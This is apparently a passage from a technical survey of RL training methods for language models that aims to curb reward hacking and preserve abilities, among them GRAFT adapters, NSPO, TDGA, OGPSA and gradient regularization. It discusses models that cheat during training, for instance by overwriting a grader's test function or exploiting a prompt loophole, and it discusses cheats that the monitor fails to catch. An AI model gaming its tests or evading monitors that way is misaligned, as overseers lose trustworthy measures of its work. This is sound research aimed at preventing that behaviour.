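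The share of cheats that the monitor catches at the start does not predict the outcome. In the banana task, the monitor missed about 80% of the cheats in the untrained model's responses, yet GRAFT succeeded. Ward and colleagues had adjusted the tasks so that ordinary RL would lead to a high rate of detectable cheating. They did not tune the tasks to favour GRAFT directly, but this condition helps GRAFT, and a developer cannot count on it in practice.

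Without the anchors, performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the starting model's in another. Leaving them out hardly mattered in Countdown-Code, where task performance was 77.8% without anchors and 79.2% with them, and cheating was rare in both cases. The 8-billion-parameter run was short, and Ward and colleagues expect that longer training would make anchors necessary there as well.

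### Why undetected cheats do not reach the retain adapter

The mask stops flagged cheats from updating the retain adapter, but unflagged cheats update both adapters and earn full reward. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why the deployed model still learns little from the unflagged cheats.

The explanation called "preempting exploration" is that undetected cheats become rare because a model that already earns full reward through a detected cheat gets no further advantage from an undetected one. This matches Countdown-Code, where the other forms of cheating never spread. It cannot explain the supervised experiment, where the recordings were fixed and still included many undetected cheats, or the toy tasks in which the model kept producing undetected cheats throughout training.

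Inoculation would shrink the update from each undetected cheat. If the forget adapter has learned to cheat in general, the full model already gives undetected cheats a high probability, and high-probability tokens have small gradients. Ward and colleagues tested a version of this in the supervised experiment. They trained a forget adapter on the labelled cheats, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on everything else. GRAFT did better, so a frozen adapter does not explain the whole effect.

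Absorption would send a larger share of each update to the forget adapter, because useful features already exist there. The best evidence comes from pretraining, where Shilov and colleagues switched all masks off after training and found that the gradients of Spanish text were concentrated in the parameters reserved for Spanish. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their toy tasks and found no strong separation, so absorption in RL on a pretrained model is still a conjecture. The explanations also have different practical consequences. If GRAFT works mainly by preempting exploration, it will fail whenever an undetected cheat earns more reward than the detected one.

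### Starting the adapters from steering vectors

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognizes at least some cheating. Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work an experiment that was meant to avoid the need for labelled responses. It used Qwen3-4B and programming problems in which the model could overwrite the grader's test function. The plan was to write roughly 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions, average the difference in hidden states across the pairs, and use the resulting steering vector to recognize cheating during training.

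At first this appeared to work perfectly because the experimenter, to save time, had inserted ready-made cheating solutions into each batch, while the honest ones came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction could tell the inserted text from the model's own, and a vector built from vampires and werewolves did just as well. Once the model generated every response, the vectors were too imprecise to control a mask. None scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale that favours precision over recall, while a vector fitted to the true labels reached 0.69.

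The experimenter then dropped the mask and used the vector only to initialize two LoRA adapters, one pointing toward cheating and the other away from it, hoping that the first would absorb the cheating learned during training. After 30 steps of GRPO, the model cheated in 52.9% of responses. Resetting the cheating adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, a drop of about 63%, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems honestly. When the signs of the two adapters were reversed, the model cheated in about 22% of responses after the reset and solved 15% of the problems. An evaluation on 32 prompts cannot reliably distinguish these results, so most of the reduction may come from removing half of the trained weights, regardless of their initial direction.

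## Projections that confine updates to chosen directions

A projection limits an update to chosen directions, whereas a mask limits it to chosen weights. A single direction can involve every weight in a matrix. Researchers have tried projections to keep safety training from damaging skills the model already has, and to keep the model from drifting into cheating during RL.

### Input side and output side

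A linear layer $y=Wx$ has the weight gradient $G=\sum_t\delta_t x_t^{\top}$, with one row per output and one column per input. A projection matrix $P$ (symmetric, with $PP=P$) can multiply $G$ from either side:

$$GP=\sum_t\delta_t\,(Px_t)^{\top},\qquad PG=\sum_t(P\delta_t)\,x_t^{\top}.$$

$GP$ is the input-side projection. If $Pk=0$ for some input $k$, a step of size $\eta$ gives $(W-\eta GP)k=Wk$, so the layer's output for $k$ stays the same. $PG$ is the output-side projection. If $Pu=0$ for some output direction $u$, then $u^{\top}(W-\eta PG)x=u^{\top}Wx$ for every input $x$. The step preserves the output's component along $u$ but can change the other components, even for inputs from tasks worth protecting.

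Take

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

where $P$ removes the direction $(1,1)$. The two products are

$$GP=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PG=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\-1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the layer's output by these amounts:

| Gradient used | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
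|---|---|---|
| $G$ | (−0.6, −0.2) | (−0.4, −0.1) |
| $GP$, input side | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| $PG$, output side | (−0.2, +0.2) | (−0.15, +0.15) |

The input-side projection keeps both of the layer's outputs unchanged for the input $(1,1)$, and the output-side projection keeps their sum unchanged for every input.

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares input-side and output-side projections in GRPO. It uses the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma uv^{\top}$, each mapping the input direction $v$ to the output direction $u$ with strength $\sigma$. The method protects the eight strongest input and output directions of each pretrained matrix by building both projections into a LoRA adapter, so the optimizer cannot leave the permitted directions.

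On a set of competition problems, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% with ordinary LoRA, 73.5% with the output-side projection, 73.6% with the input-side projection and 74.6% with both. Confining the updates to the dominant directions instead gave 62.6%, below the model's 66.5% before RL. This fits the earlier finding that training only the "principal" weights works badly, although limiting updates to eight directions also leaves little capacity to learn.

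LoRA accounts for most of the improvement over full training, which reached 59.4%. It also accounts for most of the reduction in side effects. After RL on mathematics, the model's tool-use score fell by 15.0 points with full training but rose by 0.7 with LoRA and 0.9 with the projections.

### NSPO step by step

Input-side projection comes from continual learning, which studies how to train a network on a sequence of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses the fact that every row of $G$ is a combination of the inputs in the batch. Training on a new task therefore changes a layer's response to old inputs only to the extent that the new and old inputs overlap.

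*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) applies the idea to GRPO. Its method, NSPO, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve its general abilities.

The first step is to run the original model on general text and record the inputs to each linear layer. Niu and colleagues used 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. For each layer, the recorded inputs form a matrix $K$ with one column per token.

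The second step is to find directions that these inputs do not use. $K$ has far too many columns to decompose directly, so NSPO decomposes $KK^{\top}$, whose size depends only on the layer's width. It takes this construction from *AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for changing individual facts stored in a model. The substitution loses nothing. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=v^{\top}KK^{\top}v=\|K^{\top}v\|^2=\sum_k (v\cdot k)^2 ,$$

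so an eigenvalue of zero means that no recorded input has any component along $v$. In the two-by-two example, a single recorded input $(1,1)$ gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0, which points along $(1,-1)$, produces the matrix $P$ used there.

Because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, NSPO keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below $5\times10^{-4}$ as the columns of $\hat U$ and sets $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$.

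During RL, the trainer computes the usual GRPO gradient for each matrix and replaces $G$ with $GP$. NSPO also drops GRPO's KL term, because that term pulls the policy back toward the less safe original model. In PyTorch, which stores weights with one row per output, the core of the method is short:

```python
# once, before RL; X holds one layer's inputs, tokens x width
C = torch.zeros(width, width, dtype=torch.float64)
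for X in recorded_batches:
    C += X.double().T @ X.double()
eigenvalues, V = torch.linalg.eigh(C)
U = V[:, eigenvalues < 5e-4].float()

# every optimizer step, once w.grad is complete
w.grad.copy_((w.grad @ U) @ U.T)
```

The 64-bit numbers matter because rounding errors in the eigenvalues scale with the largest eigenvalue. If the largest is 100,000, 32-bit arithmetic produces errors of around 0.01, about 20 times the cutoff.

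### Why the outputs stay fixed, and when they do not

Suppose the discarded eigenvectors account for all of $K$. Every recorded input is then perpendicular to the columns of $\hat U$, so $PK=0$. After $n$ steps with the same $P$,

$$W_nK=\Big(W_0-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{n}G_sP\Big)K=W_0K .$$

The result extends to the whole network because if the first layer's outputs on the recorded text stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the last layer. This requires projecting or freezing every trained weight, including embeddings and normalization weights.

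A small enough projected step improves the safety objective or leaves it unchanged, because the inner product of $G$ and $GP$ is $\|GP\|^2$, which is never negative. If the entire gradient lies in the protected directions, this product is zero and the step does not change the layer.

The proof assumes plain gradient steps. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) points out that Adam's update can re-enter the protected directions. Niu and colleagues also trained with weight decay, which shrinks all of $W$ regardless of $P$, though at their settings 1,000 steps would shrink it by only about 0.001%.

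It also assumes an exact null space, which rarely exists. A thousand texts contain many more tokens than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer input in an 8-billion-parameter model, so the recorded inputs will normally have some component in every direction. With a cutoff $\tau$, the guarantee becomes a bound. If $\Delta W$ is the total change and lies in the kept directions, then

$$\|\Delta W K\|^2=\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}\lambda_j\|\Delta W v_j\|^2\le\tau\,\|\Delta W\|^2 .$$

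At $\tau=5\times10^{-4}$ this is a strict limit for one layer if $KK^{\top}$ is summed over tokens, as in the formula. Adding text increases the eigenvalues of that sum, which makes the same cutoff stricter. Code that averages over tokens needs a much smaller cutoff for the same protection.

A loose cutoff can make the projection nearly useless. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined AlphaEdit's projection on Llama-3-8B and found that it removed only a few dozen directions at the default cutoff. Switching the projection off hardly affected the results over most of the range tested, because they depended mainly on a separate penalty on large updates. A stricter cutoff protected unrelated facts better but made the edits fail more often. NSPO uses a different cutoff and kind of training, so these results do not carry over directly, but they are a reason to count how many directions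 $P$ removes.

The third assumption is that the recorded text represents the abilities worth keeping. Inputs close to the recorded ones are mostly protected. In the two-by-two example, the update changes the first output for the input $(1,\,0.8)$ by −0.02 with the projection and by −0.56 without it. An ability that uses quite different inputs gets no protection. Recording more text helps, but it also leaves fewer directions for safety training, and harmful requests use much the same language as harmless ones. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that orthogonal projection works badly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

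### Safety and general ability under NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 prompts, using a safety classifier to provide the reward. The safety scores are the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, so lower is better. The general scores are percentages of correct answers, except for AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a weaker model's. All figures are averages over three runs.

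| Test | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety (lower is better)** | | | | |
| AdvBench | 1.36 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 2.23 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
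| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| **General ability (higher is better)** | | | | |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
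| LiveCodeBench (code) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

NSPO reduced harmful answers on every test. Qwen's general abilities barely declined, and Llama's largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. Some other methods were safer on SORRY-Bench but did worse on other tests. W-DOOR, for example, lowered Qwen's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench to 15.0%, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell to 57.9%. BFPO, which trains on both safety and helpfulness data, preserved general abilities about as well as NSPO, but the two models trained with it still answered 30% and 34% of SORRY-Bench requests harmfully.

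It is less clear how much of this is due to the projection. Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with GRPO, with and without the KL term. GRPO without the term made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, while adding it preserved those abilities but left the models much less safe. NSPO did well on both, which is good evidence that the projection matters. However, the paper gives the KL coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it is uncertain how strong the penalty was in this comparison.

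The choice of $K$ also made surprisingly little difference. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 83.2% with a projection built only from code and 82.9% with one built only from mathematics. Raising the cutoff a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed the score from 82.2% to 82.0%. Perhaps most general text occupies the same directions, or perhaps the run, at less than half an epoch, was too short to put these abilities at much risk. The experiments do not show whether the projection would protect a specialized skill missing from $K$, or how well it would work over thousands of steps.

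### TDGA

Trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) permits updates only along the few directions in which honest training moved the weights, whereas NSPO forbids some directions and allows the rest. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed TDGA in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* after comparing an RL run that learned to cheat with one that did not. For each weight matrix, they measured the cosine similarity between the strongest output directions of its total change at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the honest run and about 0.2 less in the cheating run, where it sometimes fell below 0.1 in the least stable layers.

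TDGA starts with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, it decomposes the change these steps produced and keeps the $K$ strongest output directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$, with singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$. Here $K$ is a number, the rank, and not NSPO's matrix of inputs. During RL, each gradient becomes

$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,\qquad \Lambda=\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

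At rank 1, $\alpha_1=1$ and this is an ordinary output-side projection. At higher ranks it shrinks the components it keeps, because the weights add up to 1 and each is therefore below 1. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and a gradient with components $(4,4)$ along the two directions becomes $(3,1)$. A true projection would leave it at $(4,4)$. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) is a precedent for scaling directions instead of keeping or removing them.

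Applying the operation twice gives $(2.25,\,0.25)$, so it must run only once per optimizer step, not after every microbatch. Raising the rank adds directions and also weakens the existing ones, so comparing ranks tests two changes at once.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole:

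| True reward | Plain RL | TDGA, rank 1 | TDGA, rank 5 | TDGA, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.190 | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.00 | 0.514 | 0.529 | 0.510 |

Under plain RL, the reward with the loophole available approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, which suggests that the model was using the loophole. The rank-1 run did not reach that level in 400 steps. The rank-5 and rank-10 runs began to cheat after about 200 steps. At the stated batch size, two epochs are roughly 190 steps if that size counts responses, so the table may stop just before those two runs began to cheat. The paper also compares TDGA with two methods that regularize the gradient, and both delayed cheating less than TDGA did.

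TDGA prevented a complete collapse over these two epochs, but it beat plain RL's best point by only 0.017 to 0.036. A developer who can measure the true reward could get most of the benefit by stopping plain RL early.

Confining each matrix to one output direction also slows all learning. A run confined to random directions, or one with a lower learning rate, would show whether the clean directions matter, but the study includes neither. It covers one model and one task, and Deng and colleagues call it preliminary.

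### OGPSA and what RL would require

Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA) protects abilities more directly, by looking at how an update would affect the loss on examples of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each set they computed the gradient $r_i$ of the loss with respect to all the model's weights. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ affects that loss by

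$$L_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)-L_i(\theta)\approx r_i\cdot\Delta\theta ,$$

so a change perpendicular to $r_i$ leaves the loss the same to first order. OGPSA turns the reference gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$, and subtracts the safety gradient's component along them:

$$g'=g-UU^{\top}g .$$

If the only reference gradient points along $(1,1)$, the projection changes the gradient $(3,4)$ to $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. It removes the component along the reference gradient whether that component would have harmed or helped the reference task. The protection is also weaker in theory than NSPO's, because it covers an average loss rather than each layer's response to each input, and it holds only for small steps.

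Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones. Supervised safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 64.3% to 57.3%. With OGPSA, the score fell only to 63.0%, but jailbreak resistance was 87.4% instead of 90.5%. With DPO, OGPSA raised jailbreak resistance from 63.6% to 72.6% and left IFEval almost unchanged. Llama3.1-8B recovered less, scoring 60.3% on IFEval after supervised training with OGPSA, compared with 67.3% originally. None of these results has error bars.

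The reference gradients depend on the current weights, so they go out of date as training changes the model. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, DPO without the projection lowered Qwen's score from 3.3% to 1.6%. With the projection, the score was 3.4% when the reference gradients were recomputed every five steps, 2.9% when they were recomputed every ten steps, and 1.5% when they were computed only once.

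Sun and colleagues suggest that the method also suits RL but do not test it. The projection itself would fit easily into a GRPO trainer, between the last microbatch and norm clipping:

```
every R steps:
    r_i = gradient of reference loss i at the current weights
    U = perpendicular unit vectors spanning r_1, ..., r_M
every optimizer step:
    g = complete GRPO gradient
    g = g - U (U^T g)
    clip g, then take the optimizer step
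```

The reference gradients are harder to handle because they need separate backward passes that do not add to `.grad`, and each gradient is as large as the model's full gradient. When GPUs hold the gradient in slices, they also have to sum their partial dot products before any of them can subtract the component along a reference gradient.

The refresh interval would need retuning. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps for supervised training and 5 for DPO, and nobody has measured how fast reference gradients change direction during GRPO. Logging the cosine similarity between each old reference gradient and its replacement would show whether the interval is too long.

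Sun and colleagues computed the reference loss on fixed answers, but a reasoning model trained with RL may solve a problem in a way unlike any stored answer. Its loss on those answers could then rise even though its ability had not declined. Rewarded samples on a reference task would reflect ability better, but their gradient would be noisy, and groups with equal rewards would provide no gradient.

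### Choosing a subspace and getting it wrong

| | NSPO | TDGA | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | layer inputs on general text | weight changes in a clean supervised run | loss gradients on reference tasks |
| Where it acts | input side of each matrix | output side of each matrix | all weights as one vector |
| What it permits | directions that general text barely uses | 1 to 10 output directions per matrix | everything except a few directions |
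| Refresh in the experiments | none | none | every 5 steps (DPO) or 30 (supervised) |
| Tested in RL | yes, with GRPO | yes | no |

In NSPO, $K$ slowly becomes outdated because small changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones. An exact version would never need a refresh, because protected inputs would stay the same in every layer. TDGA's directions describe what the model needed to learn at the start, which may not be what it needs later. Deng and colleagues say that updating these directions during training has given positive results, but they report no figures.

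The harm from a badly chosen subspace depends on the method. If NSPO's general text omits an ability, RL can erode that ability while scores on every protected benchmark hold steady. Safety training stalls if the text covers too much, but that failure is visible in the reward.

TDGA blocks useful learning if its trusted directions are wrong. If the clean data contains a shortcut, the shortcut's directions would become the trusted ones. Even with good directions, TDGA does not constrain the input side, so a model could learn to read a correct-looking answer from a leaked hint and produce it through a trusted output direction.

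Choosing the wrong reference examples in OGPSA mostly has no effect, since removing two directions out of billions hardly changes an unrelated gradient. With DPO, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA using only the helpfulness examples and 3.2% using only the truthfulness examples. But in supervised training, 200 grade-school math problems preserved the SimpleQA score almost as well as the intended reference sets, so it is hard to predict which examples will work.

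Logging the ratio $\|g'\|/\|g\|$ for each matrix helps to detect a projection that removes almost nothing (a ratio near 1 throughout training) or almost everything (a ratio near 0). Even when the ratio is in between, only tests of the protected abilities can establish that the directions are the right ones.

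## Adding a second gradient to the policy gradient

Unlike a mask or a projection, an auxiliary gradient can add a training signal that the rewards did not supply, such as one that moves the model toward trusted examples. How hard it is to implement depends mainly on whether the trainer needs access to each gradient separately before adding them.

### When one backward pass is enough

If the trainer only needs a weighted sum, it can add the losses, because

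$$\nabla(L_{\text{policy}}+\alpha L_{\text{aux}})=g+\alpha h .$$

GRPO's KL term enters this way, in the same backward pass as the reward. A supervised loss on trusted data needs forward passes of its own, since its examples come from a dataset, but its gradient can still accumulate in the same `.grad`:

```
for each microbatch of sampled responses:
    grpo_loss(microbatch).backward()
for each microbatch of trusted examples:
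    (alpha * supervised_loss(microbatch)).backward()
clip, then take the optimizer step
```

*SRFT* (2025) sums a supervised loss and an RL loss in this way, and in a preliminary comparison the combined training was more efficient than supervised training followed by RL. Developers mostly guess at $\alpha$. According to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), they use fixed values, decay schedules, or rules based on entropy or gradient statistics.

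The balance between the gradients shifts during training even when $\alpha$ is fixed. GRPO gets no policy gradient from prompts on which every response succeeds, so a supervised loss gains influence as the model learns to solve its prompts. The KL gradient starts at zero, because the policy and the reference are initially identical, and grows as they diverge. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

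### When the gradients have to stay apart

A trainer that compares two gradients, or rescales one to match the length of the other, needs both of them complete. One of them then needs a buffer of its own, as large as the gradient itself:

```
for each microbatch:
    policy_loss(microbatch).backward()
g = copy of .grad
set .grad to zero
for each microbatch:
    auxiliary_loss(microbatch).backward()
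h = .grad
.grad = combine(g, h)
clip, then take the optimizer step
```

`g` has to be a copy made with `clone()`. If it shares memory with `.grad`, zeroing `.grad` in place also zeroes `g`.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, keep two reward gradients apart while training an agent to use external tools. One reward scores the relevance and coherence of the agent's written reasoning and applies only to the reasoning tokens. The other scores its tool calls and final answers and applies only to those tokens. Both still update the same weights, so they can conflict. When $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, a small step that helps one objective harms the other, and the trainer removes the conflicting part from both gradients:

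$$g'=\Big(g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2\Big)+\Big(g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1\Big).$$

For $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, the plain sum is $(2,2)$. It is perpendicular to $g_2$, so a small step would leave the second objective unchanged. The formula gives $(2,2)+(-0.4,\,1.2)=(1.6,\,3.2)$, which improves both objectives. Du and colleagues point out that this holds for small steps and exact gradients, and does not guarantee steady improvement in training. Their agent's success rate on a tool-use benchmark rose from 15.8% to 26.3%, but the comparison is between the untrained model and the whole training recipe, so it does not measure the effect of the projection.

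Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, separated GRPO's reward gradient from its KL gradient in an 8-billion-parameter model. In the middle and deep MLP layers, the two pointed in opposing directions throughout training, which they treat as a likely cause of GRPO's instability. However, a working KL penalty should also produce this opposition, since its purpose is to pull the policy back from where the rewards have taken it. Removing the whole conflicting part of the reward gradient would be drastic, because to first order the KL divergence could then only fall on steps where the two gradients conflict, however small $\beta$ is. Qiang and colleagues instead adjust how much they remove based on how noisy the two gradients are, and they do so only in the MLP layers to save computation.

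### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization also needs two passes, because its second gradient is the gradient of the same loss at different weights, and the trainer can't compute those weights until the first gradient is complete. It adds a penalty on the squared norm of the gradient:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 .$$

A large gradient means that the loss changes quickly when the weights change, so the penalty favours regions where the loss is flat. Differentiating it gives $g+\gamma Hg$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a language model $H$ is far too large to compute, but the method needs only the product $Hg$, which measures how the gradient changes along its own direction. Two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate it:

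$$Hg\approx\frac{h-g}{\varepsilon},\qquad h=\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon g),\qquad g'=g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(h-g).$$

For the loss $\tfrac12\theta_1^2+5\theta_2^2$, the gradient at the weights $(2,1)$ is $g=(2,10)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the shifted weights are $(2.02,\,1.1)$ and the gradient there is $h=(2.02,\,11)$. The estimate of $Hg$ is therefore $(2,100)$, and with $\gamma=0.05$ the combined gradient is $(2.1,\,15)$. The penalty increases the first component of the gradient by 5% and the second by 50%, because the loss curves more sharply along the second weight.

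Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied this estimate for image classifiers, and Ackermann and colleagues brought it to GRPO. One training step runs as follows:

```
g = gradient of the loss over all microbatches
g = clip(g, 10)
saved = copy of the weights
weights = weights + eps * g      # transformer blocks only
h = gradient of the loss on the same responses
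h = clip(h, 10)
weights = saved
.grad = g + (gamma / eps) * (h - g)
clip to norm 1, then take the optimizer step
```

Since $g$ is the gradient of the loss, adding $\varepsilon g$ to the weights makes the policy slightly worse, and $h$ is the gradient at those shifted weights. Restoring the weights from a copy is safer than subtracting $\varepsilon g$, because rounding can leave them slightly different from the original.

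The paper's update formula multiplies the difference by $\gamma/2$, but its pseudocode uses $\gamma$, so anyone reproducing the experiments who copies a value into the wrong version would be off by a factor of two. The mathematics experiments set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. When $\gamma=\varepsilon$, the two copies of $g$ cancel and the combined gradient is just $h$. Karakida and colleagues show that this special case is a form of sharpness-aware minimization, an older method that updates the weights with a gradient taken at a shifted point.

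A trainer that stores its weights only in BF16 can lose most of the shift to rounding. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $g$ clipped to a norm of 10, the shift has a length of at most 0.01. Spread evenly over 1.5 billion weights, that is about 0.0000003 per weight, but a BF16 weight of 0.02 needs a change roughly 200 times as large before its stored value moves. $h$ would then come out almost equal to $g$, which can be detected by logging $\|h-g\|/\|g\|$.

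### Why not differentiate twice?

PyTorch can also compute $Hg$ exactly by differentiating the gradient, which is called double backpropagation. For a network with $L$ layers, Karakida and colleagues count about $9L$ matrix multiplications for double backpropagation and $6L$ for finite differences. Double backpropagation also has to keep the activations, backward signals and gradients of every layer in memory at once.

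Double backward passes may not run at all for large models. PyTorch's FSDP divides the weights among GPUs and uses hooks on the backward pass to gather and release them. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_sharded_data_parallel*, which documents the first version of FSDP, lists double backward passes as not working because of how FSDP registers these hooks. Finite differences require only ordinary forward and backward passes, and each GPU can shift its own slice of the weights. The same documentation warns against changing weights between a forward pass and its backward pass, but the procedure here shifts and restores them only when no backward pass is pending.

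### The choices that kept it stable

Ackermann and colleagues shift only the attention, MLP and normalization weights inside the transformer blocks, not the embeddings or the output layer. They suspect that shifting the embeddings affects the model too strongly. They clip each of the two gradients to a norm of 10 to stop occasional spikes from destabilizing training, and the trainer then clips the combined gradient. Their $\varepsilon$ is far below the 0.05 to 0.1 that worked best for image classifiers.

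They also compute both gradients on the same responses. Strictly, $h$ should use responses sampled from the shifted policy, or importance weights that correct for the difference. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, those weights had a standard deviation of about 0.25 and ranged from roughly 0.6 to 1.4, so the two policies were fairly similar. The table gives win rates against reference summaries for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarize Reddit posts:

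| Version | $\gamma=0.0003$ | $\gamma=0.001$ | $\gamma=0.003$ | $\gamma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: same responses, blocks only | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| With importance weights | 52.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% |
| With new responses for $h$ | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Shifting all weights | 48.9% | 49.1% | 53.6% | 47.0% |

The standard version has the best single result, but each number comes from one seed, and much of its lead comes from one value of $\gamma$. Still, there is good reason to expect new responses to do badly, because gradients estimated from different samples differ by chance, and the formula multiplies that difference by $\gamma/\varepsilon$, which is 10 in the last column. With the same responses, $g$ and $h$ share much of their sampling noise, and the shared part cancels.

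Some trainers add an importance correction without the developer noticing. If GRPO's probability ratio $r$ uses log-probabilities stored before the shift, it is no longer 1 in the second pass, so it reweights the tokens, and clipping may remove the gradient from some of them. Using the current log-probabilities, detached, instead of the stored ones in both passes reproduces the standard version.

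### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a penalty on the gradient should reduce reward hacking because hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks. For example, if an odd arrangement of brackets raises a wrong answer's score, a small change to the answer makes the score drop sharply, whereas a good answer remains good after slight rewording.

Their proof concerns reward models trained on human or AI preferences. Such models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring answer $a_1$ to $a_2$ is $\sigma(R(a_1)-R(a_2))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most $L\delta$ between answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other (here $L$ is a constant, not the loss). Call such a pair sharp if the reward model's scores differ by more than $K$, with $K>L\delta$. The reward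 model must be wrong about every sharp pair. If a policy produces sharp pairs with probability $P$, then the reward model's loss on that policy's answers exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P .$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013.

If the reward model's average score falls only slightly when the weights move a short distance, it also falls only slightly when the policy's average action moves. The score therefore cannot be steep near that average action, so at least one action in a sharp pair must lie far from it, and such actions are rare. This argument assumes that the policy outputs points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise of fixed size, and that the reward model varies smoothly over that space.

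Language models satisfy neither assumption literally, since they choose discrete tokens and there is no agreed distance between two answers. The Lipschitz assumption is especially doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit turns a right answer into a wrong one. The inequality also proves only that sharp pairs imply errors, not that a flat reward is correct. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score is flat but useless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect optima, which could cause reward hacking and make the gradient norm a misleading warning signal, though they did not see this happen. The policy gradient also vanishes when a model gives the same answer every time, so a small norm may reflect a lack of variety rather than a flat reward.

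The measurements show the predicted association. On the summarization task, the gradient norm fell along with the sensitivity to random weight changes and the reward model's loss. With strong regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter model moved to a region where the reward model was more accurate than at the start of training. In a run on grade-school math with a language model as judge, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began.

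### Results on AlpacaFarm, GSM8K and MATH

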